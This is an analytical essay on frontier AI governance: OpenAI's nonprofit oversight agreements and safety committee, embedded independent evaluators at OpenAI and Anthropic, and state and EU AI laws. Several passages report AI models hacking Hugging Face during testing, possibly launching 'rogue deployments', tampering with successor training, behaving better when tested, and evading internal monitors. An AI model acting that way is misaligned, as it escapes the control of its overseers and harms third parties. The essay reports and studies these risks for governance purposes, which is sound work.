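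The remaining clauses let the states monitor OpenAI. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its Class N shares. That is long enough to ask a court to intervene, though the notice requirement does not include a veto. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the plan. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

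Finally, the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The memorandum gives no date for the first report, but Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review of OpenAI's first months under the agreements, expected it around late October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December.

### How a release is decided

Chief executive Sam Altman or a stand-in, not the committee, makes day-to-day release decisions after hearing from the company's Safety Advisory Group. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, the group judges which dangers to test for, whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough.

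Before the company releases a model, the committee can ask for more data, which delays the release until the company supplies it. It can also demand further safeguards or refuse to allow the release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and that nobody had objected. If management ignored a refusal, it would presumably break the company's contract with the Foundation, and the Foundation could dismiss the company's directors. If the Foundation did nothing, the attorneys general could act against it.

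It is less clear whether management needs the committee's approval for every release or only for those the committee decides to examine. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having final authority over new models, but OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. The Preparedness Framework doesn't resolve this. The version current in September 2026 dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it left out the power to halt releases, which OpenAI later confirmed to the two states.

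Release is also a late stage to intervene. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. The committee's remit covers development, so it could presumably have demanded safer tests, but only if it knew about the problem. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

### Nine directors with two jobs

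In its September review, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI had kept five and presumed it was keeping another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the duty to consider only the mission, the resources for the Foundation, and the independence of the company's board. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

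The most obvious weakness is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. They include Altman, who therefore helps govern the charity that supervises him. The nine must serve the mission and the public as directors of the Foundation, but as directors of the company they must also consider its shareholders, except on safety and security. Not For Private Gain argues that if their main loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors is "effectively meaningless", because they would be using it on themselves.

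Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board know its business, whereas a board of outsiders would depend on what management chose to tell it. But the Foundation could get most of this benefit by giving other outsiders the same rights as Kolter, who can attend the company's board meetings and read its papers without being one of its directors.

Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six such directors among the ten who served before September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, also cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, the director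 Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held shares.

A customer doesn't necessarily gain when OpenAI's share price rises, so these ties are not all equally worrying. But customers want better models soon, and may not want to quarrel with an important supplier. The agreements let the company's board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only director who is also a manager, so OpenAI easily meets a narrow reading of the independence requirement.

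The agreements' main remedy for divided loyalty is the yearly training, which the company's chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers. This seems unlikely to do much, because directors who face a conflict between a billion-dollar launch and the mission probably know it already.

The Foundation took a more serious step on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He can also observe the company's board without voting. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on keeping AI in line with human intentions, and later served as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He was also advising the American government on AI, and the Foundation announced that in that job he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

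Christiano is a critic of the AI industry, including OpenAI. According to Jordan News, he has said that it is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation argues that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He also gives the committee the kind of specialist that Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's Trust.

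*OpenAI Report Card* credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirement but not the intent, and suggests that the appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. It is slightly uncertain whether OpenAI met even the minimum in California, where the text calls for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on that board, which could mean someone already there in October 2025. Delaware's summary calls only for two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano clearly satisfies that.

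Christiano's powers matter more than the motive. He and Kolter hold two of the eleven votes on the full board, so they can't dismiss anyone without other directors' votes. They have a better chance of influencing a release through the committee, but the agreements require only its chair to stay off the company's board, so directors who sit on both boards can fill the remaining seats and outvote them.

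### A committee without a staff

Kolter, Christiano and their colleagues on the committee are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone helps them full-time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive.

Taylor's view of the Foundation helps explain this. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) presents the restructuring as a way for the Foundation to gain "significant resources" and use them. Asked in court whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, Taylor, the chairman, said that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It makes sense for the researchers to be at the company, but someone at the Foundation has to be able to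 tell whether they are right and whether management is listening to them.

*OpenAI Report Card* treats the lack of staff as a likely failure to meet the memorandum's terms, but the relevant clause only obliges the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. It doesn't set a minimum number of staff for the committee. If the Foundation never asks for help, it could therefore go without, and most of the people who would have to ask also sit on the company's board. Even if they did ask, the employees lent to the Foundation would be checking their own employer's work.

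The committee's authority is also vague because the agreements don't define "safety and security" exactly. A decision to release a model that could help people build weapons surely counts. A Pentagon contract or a decision to train a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor might count too. Management has an interest in a narrow definition, and if the contract contains one, the public can't see it. Not For Private Gain also objects that the duty to consider only the mission doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could conflict with the mission.

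Another problem is that the mission statements of the Foundation and the company don't mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar quoted in Fortune, says this means "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The omission matters because directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety. The attorneys general can fairly reply that Jennings describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, and that the Charter, which the company must use to carry out the mission, has long-term safety among its principles. It is also difficult to see how an unsafe AGI could benefit all of humanity.

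### What a flotation could change

Since filing to go public, OpenAI has told employees that it aims to list by 2027, and Altman has ruled out listing in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

An IPO would not by itself remove the Foundation's powers. The company can't change the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent, and the Foundation must tell the attorneys general before it consents. The committee's approval right is less secure, because it rests on a contract that outsiders haven't read. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N rights and the approval right will survive.

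New shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. This dilution may already have begun. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22% if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 went into new shares. On the same assumption about votes as before, removing a director would then take the votes of about 86% of the other shareholders' shares, down from 90%. That would still require broad agreement, and the other shareholders could not choose the successor, but directors who want to keep their seats might start paying more attention to the share price.

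### Who can enforce the purpose

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself. He had given it $38 million in its early years, and he argued that its move to a for-profit structure broke a charitable trust, a binding promise to use the money for a charitable purpose. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest early investor, to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts had no conditions attached.

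The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, allowed the claim to go to trial, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported in January 2026. The outcome of the trial depended on whether Musk had sued within the three-year limit. He said the breach was not complete, or he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

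On 18 May 2026 the jury decided in two hours that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. The ruling left OpenAI's structure in place without approving it. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

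With Musk's claims dismissed, enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the concessions ensure that OpenAI will use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and give priority to safety. Jennings warned soon afterwards that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public". Critics think the attorneys general settled for too little, but without them the Foundation would probably have lost control of the company altogether.

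Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

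The suit is an imperfect test of nonprofit control. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which a state can also use against businesses that no charity controls. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. But Bonta also wants the court to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged violations.

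The complaint also raises doubts about how much the states can learn about OpenAI. The memorandum promises Bonta's office "timely information" about the company's operations, along with the regular meetings. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is right, California can't find out what happened inside the company, even with a signed agreement and the power to sue.

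## The case for independent evaluators inside the companies

California complains that it can't find out enough about what happens inside OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have a similar problem, because most of what they know about a model comes from the company that built it. Supporters of embedded evaluation want outside specialists to work inside the companies, with nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators can only investigate and report their findings, either to the public or to people with the power to stop a release or dismiss someone.

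### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models remotely. Developers gave them online access to a nearly finished model, usually shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported outside testing before release since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 covered hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

Apollo Research is an evaluation group that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because some of the worst dangers arise when a company uses a model internally. For example, a model might set itself running without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's habits, such as whether it monitors everything the model does and how staff respond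 to a warning. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested.

The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument well, because it happened before there was a finished product to check.

There is some evidence that working inside a company helps evaluators. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that METR found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. One person's three weeks of work is a small sample, but it's hard to see how a remote tester would have found that flaw.

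Evaluators need more than physical access to a company's offices. In July and August METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Access to a company's private documents can be as useful to evaluators as access to its private systems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence.

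In its next public report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone who had read only the public report could not have known how close these figures were to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

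### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues define employee-like access as access comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Other employees, such as those in sales, may know very little about a model's dangers. The paper sets out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make.

They must decide what the evaluator may examine. The paper recommends starting with how the company monitors and restricts its internal AI agents, and whether models deceive people or cheat on their tasks. They must also decide how the evaluator gathers information, which can come from computer systems, documents and people. The paper's rule is that evaluators should get whatever they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

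Duration and timing are separate choices. An assessment can last for a fixed or flexible period or continue indefinitely, and it can take place when the developer invites it, at regular intervals, after an incident or without warning. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because models, tools and permissions change constantly, so last month's findings may no longer apply. Continuous access also makes it harder for a company to fix or hide problems just before a visit.

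The parties then need to agree on terms covering access, security, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. They also need to decide how much the public will learn, from nothing to a detailed report. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions.

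The last choice is who should be told about a serious problem that the company hasn't fixed. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for responding, and to refer unresolved concerns to its board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Trust. Eventually, they want the most serious cases to go to a government. These referrals would inform overseers who have the power to act but lack the information they need.

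### From pledge to contract

Dario Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman followed on 12 September with a promise of employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis also backed the idea. (Anthropic and OpenAI made a looser promise to use independent evaluators in an accord with the White House.)

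Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have turned the September pledges into working arrangements by early December. xAI seems to have offered nothing beyond Musk's support. Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, did give METR access to their most capable internal models earlier in the year, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing. But under the terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

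Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. They have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

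OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The table compares the main arrangements, with a dash where a term remains unclear.

| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access | Who pays | Publication and redaction | Escalation |
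|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Ongoing; the research assessment took 11 weeks | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No fee for the research assessment; free use of models | No veto over conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information | – |
| Anthropic, Accenture | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Intended to be comparable to an employee's | Each expects to invest at least $1 billion | – | – |
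| OpenAI, Apollo | Whether models subvert human control | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | – | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions | – |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | – | Model internals | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | – |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a test of monitoring may follow | – | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | – | – | – |
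| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A few models, selected tests and safety documents | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Public report, but nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions | OpenAI executives, then the Safety and Security Committee, or the committee directly |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that conversations matter because employees "tell you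 what you're missing".

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Her claim is probably true too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but calls the programme an apparent retreat from what Altman promised.

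OpenAI wants assessors to test "safety claims", specific assertions about a model that evidence can confirm or refute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes how the company combines these into a "safety case", an argument that it is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) favours a similar approach. This lets a report end with a clear answer, but a less obvious limit is that a developer that writes the claims also chooses the questions. The worst problem may be one that nobody thought to make a claim about, so it matters whether evaluators can move freely around the company and ask people what worries them.

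### When OpenAI declines to confirm a finding

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. One claim it is testing is that models have not attempted to subvert human control while OpenAI used them internally. An engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that nobody read the warnings from one of the company's monitoring systems for several weeks. In that case, a model could have made such an attempt during those weeks without anyone noticing.

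Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it needs either independent proof or a formal attestation from OpenAI, meaning a statement the company stands behind. If Apollo asks for the attestation and OpenAI declines, Apollo would need independent proof to publish.

Apollo can still look for proof in the monitoring records and publish the finding if they show that the warnings went unread. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for the finding, but may not request removals simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

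If the records don't settle the matter, Apollo has to leave out what the engineer said. It may report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo might therefore write that it could not confirm that models had never attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI declined to attest to relevant information. Readers would know that something was missing, but not that the warnings had gone unread. It is unclear how precisely Apollo could describe the missing information, since a precise enough description would reveal it.

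The rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers can be wrong and a casual remark is weak evidence. But if OpenAI declines, readers can't tell whether the engineer was mistaken, the subject is confidential, or the story is true and embarrassing. The rule also gives the company the most control over what staff know but nobody has written down, which is what evaluators most need conversations to discover.

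The engineer may never speak up. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, so OpenAI would learn who had come forward. OpenAI has also dismissed researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. Whether or not the accusation was fair, the dismissals give their former colleagues a reason to be careful around evaluators.

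### What redaction leaves

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is easier to judge because it has produced a full report. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's team did the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

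Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusions. But the company made extensive use of its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

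The reason for the redactions is respectable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself speed up AI research. METR was also allowed to disclose the redactions and list what it could and couldn't discuss. But it describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and no outsider can check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The public still has to rely on trust, but trusting METR is an improvement over trusting Anthropic because METR has no product to sell to Anthropic's customers.

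### Why companies limit access

Trade secrets are the companies' most obvious concern. An embedded evaluator will overhear things unrelated to the assessment, and what they remember can't be redacted. An evaluator could later join a rival, although so could any employee. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival, and point out that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less of a risk than the developer's own staff.

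Security is another reason to embed evaluators. METR reported in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year, in one of which attackers stole a key for using public models. This gives companies a reason to be wary of sharing more sensitive access. Evaluators who work on company computers in company offices don't need to take such access outside the company.

Companies also worry about lawsuits, because a report on a company's failures can end up as evidence against it. A court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a security consultant's analysis of a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators in therefore takes a legal risk that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluations are meant to find embarrassing things, and that companies will mostly have to accept this risk. They also mention possible exit clauses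 that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses would be a bad idea, because developers would be most likely to use them when the findings were worst.

Some safeguards work against the purpose of embedding evaluators. Supervising evaluators and keeping them away from unrelated work protects secrets, but also makes chance discoveries and frank conversations less likely. Even if a company can justify nearly every restriction individually, the restrictions together can leave an evaluator seeing very little.

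### The Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September, before most of the contracts were public, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions that its signatories considered necessary for a credible assessment. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce.

Evaluators should have the same access as a developer's own senior risk assessors, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to this, but OpenAI's arrangements don't, given the approved lists and lack of access to Slack.

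The letter also calls for evaluators to publish their methods, their findings and the terms they work under. Redactions would be temporary and allowed only to protect a few interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security. Both companies let evaluators describe their limits, which is valuable. But Anthropic may redact any non-public information, and OpenAI forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that exist only inside the company, even though the programme's main justification is that the danger can arise before release.

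Transluce did get direct contact with an oversight body, which the letter asks for and Anthropic hasn't clearly offered METR. It can take complaints straight to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including what the public can't see, though its members may not read them closely.

On paper, both companies meet the letter's call for several evaluators with different expertise. Another condition is protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. Little in the public terms addresses this, although evaluators probably fear most that a company will politely decline to renew the arrangement.

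The remaining condition is independence. Developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

### How independent are the evaluators?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its research assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Both accept computing or free use of models, which they need to run the tests. This seems mostly harmless, because an evaluator can't use free model access to cover expenses such as rent.

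Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI. Turning down that much money suggests some independence. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't really oversight if the findings go mainly to the company.

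Accenture has the clearest commercial ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the firm as qualified by its experience in helping businesses use AI. That work also creates a conflict of interest, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Accenture could lose business if it found Claude unsafe. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially. Accenture may pass that test because it is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it appears to fail the Forum's stricter rule against other significant business.

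Refusing money doesn't remove every incentive, because an organisation that exists to evaluate frontier models needs their developers to give it access. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Even someone who would never knowingly hide a finding might therefore think it wise to write a tactful first report.

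METR's record is somewhat reassuring. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and got deeper access later in the year. But Anthropic could tolerate that criticism because METR agreed with its main conclusion. Nobody yet knows what would happen to an evaluator who called a new model too dangerous to release.

### What auditors learned about being paid by the audited

Financial auditing has long had this problem, because companies choose and pay the accountants who check their books. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's auditing of the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Andersen soon followed.

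The United States kept the system of company-paid audits but changed its rules in 2002. Auditors may no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures are being checked, chooses the auditor. A public regulator inspects the audit firms. Senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client, a rule that Charnock and colleagues cite as a model for AI evaluators.

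Pollution audits provide good evidence that such arrangements matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors were paid from a central fund and knew their measurements might be rechecked. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the effect of changing how auditors were paid is uncertain.

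AI evaluation has almost none of these safeguards. Developers choose their evaluators, no regulator inspects the evaluators' work, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay them. Nonprofits that refuse fees avoid Andersen's conflict of interest, but they need donations, which probably cannot support continuous assessment of every frontier developer. A common fund that developers must pay into would be better. If contributions were voluntary, the least cooperative companies could stay out.

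One of the auditing reforms would need no new law. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Trust could choose the evaluators themselves and decide whether to invite them back.

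## The case for binding law, and the case for voluntary pledges

Anthropic's Trust, OpenAI's committee and the evaluators inside both companies exist because the companies agreed to them. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are enforceable, but they bind only OpenAI. Supporters of binding law want to require every frontier developer to meet the same minimum rules. Defenders of voluntary pledges expect such rules to arrive late, protect the largest companies and slow American developers while Chinese ones catch up.

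### The argument for law

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each discovers that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Building better safeguards would take two months. Each company might be willing to wait if the other did. But a company that waits alone loses customers, and the public gains little, because the rival's dangerous model is on sale anyway. A pledge solves this problem only if each company trusts the other to keep it. A regulator that can stop both companies removes much of the reason to hurry.

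A state can also demand information that a company would rather withhold, while an evaluator the company turns away can only complain or leave. Bonta's trouble getting answers from OpenAI suggests that such demands work less well in practice than in theory, but he can at least take the dispute to court.

Pledges have a mixed record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they handle their models' risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental, and it faced no penalty for the delay.

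Some developers accept much of this argument. In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

### The argument for pledges

The obvious weakness of law is that it is slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares its pace to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the US Congress in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

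Laws can also go out of date. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but developers keep learning to get more capability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below that threshold. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He proposes a market of independent verifiers under government supervision, which would still take a law. A company can change its own safety rules in a week, and it can be franker with people who have no power to fine it.

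Competition with China is another argument against binding law. An American law that delays a model by three months does not delay DeepSeek or Moonshot. China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, but its rules are largely about political content. American law could cover Chinese models sold in America, although it would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download. The China argument is fairly strong against a slow licensing system, but much weaker against a duty to publish test results, because publishing them takes a company very little time.

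### The laws already passed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessment in a report published with each new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

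Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report it under this law.

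New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold and a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the states' preference for disclosure over liability partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a tougher California bill vetoed in 2024.

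Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law and follows a similar pattern. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Through an audit, the state can learn whether a company follows its published framework without relying on the company's own judgment.

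The EU's AI Act goes further. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to comply, which includes sending a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in another way.

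| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| They report to | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, with some publication |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
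| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None in the act | None in the act | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |

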